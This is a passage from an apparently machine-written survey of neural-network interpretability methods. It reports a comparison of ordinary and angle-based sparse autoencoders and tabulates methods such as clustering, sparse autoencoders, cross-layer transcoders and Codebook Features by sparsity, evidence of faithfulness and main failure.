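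*Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) compared ordinary SAEs with SAEs that choose latents by angle, ignoring the activation's length. The two were equally good at reconstruction, and a language model scored their interpretability within 2.1 points of each other. But the angle-based SAE's latents were 14.6 per cent better at detecting known concepts. Only 13.4 per cent of the ordinary SAE's 64,450 working latents mainly represented a direction, and the rest responded mostly to the activation's length. As with the partly random SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues tested, good scores for reconstruction and interpretability did not reveal a large difference in what the latents represented.

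### The methods compared

The table lists the main methods with the best evidence that each is faithful. L0 is counted per activation, or per codebook where a network has several.

| Method | Network interpreted | L0 | Strength | Evidence of faithfulness | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering | frozen | 1 | no | removing a centroid changes predictions | needs a cluster for each combination of properties |
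| VQLC | frozen | 1 | no | removing a concept lowers the model's confidence | concept vectors come from the encoder's space, not the model's |
| CLVQ-VAE | frozen, two layers | 1 | no | removing a code lowers a probe's accuracy | the decoder can bypass the codes |
| Sparse autoencoder | frozen | commonly 32 to 150 | yes | splicing preserves most predictions | latents may not be the features the network uses |
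| SAE trained on the output | frozen | 27.5 in one GPT-2 layer | yes | similar loss with fewer latents | may change the computation in later layers |
| Cross-layer transcoder | original with its MLPs replaced | about 100 | yes | changes to latents mostly have the predicted effects | can skip intermediate steps |
| Mixture of factor analyzers | frozen | usually 1 region, with 10 local directions | within regions | changing a region or offset changes specific answers | directions have no shared meaning across regions |
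| Codebook Features | retrained with codes | 1 to 128 | no | swapping codes redirects predictions | less accurate, and may differ from the original network |
| Transformer Programs | trained from scratch | 1 value per variable | mostly no | the program is the network itself | hard to train beyond small tasks |
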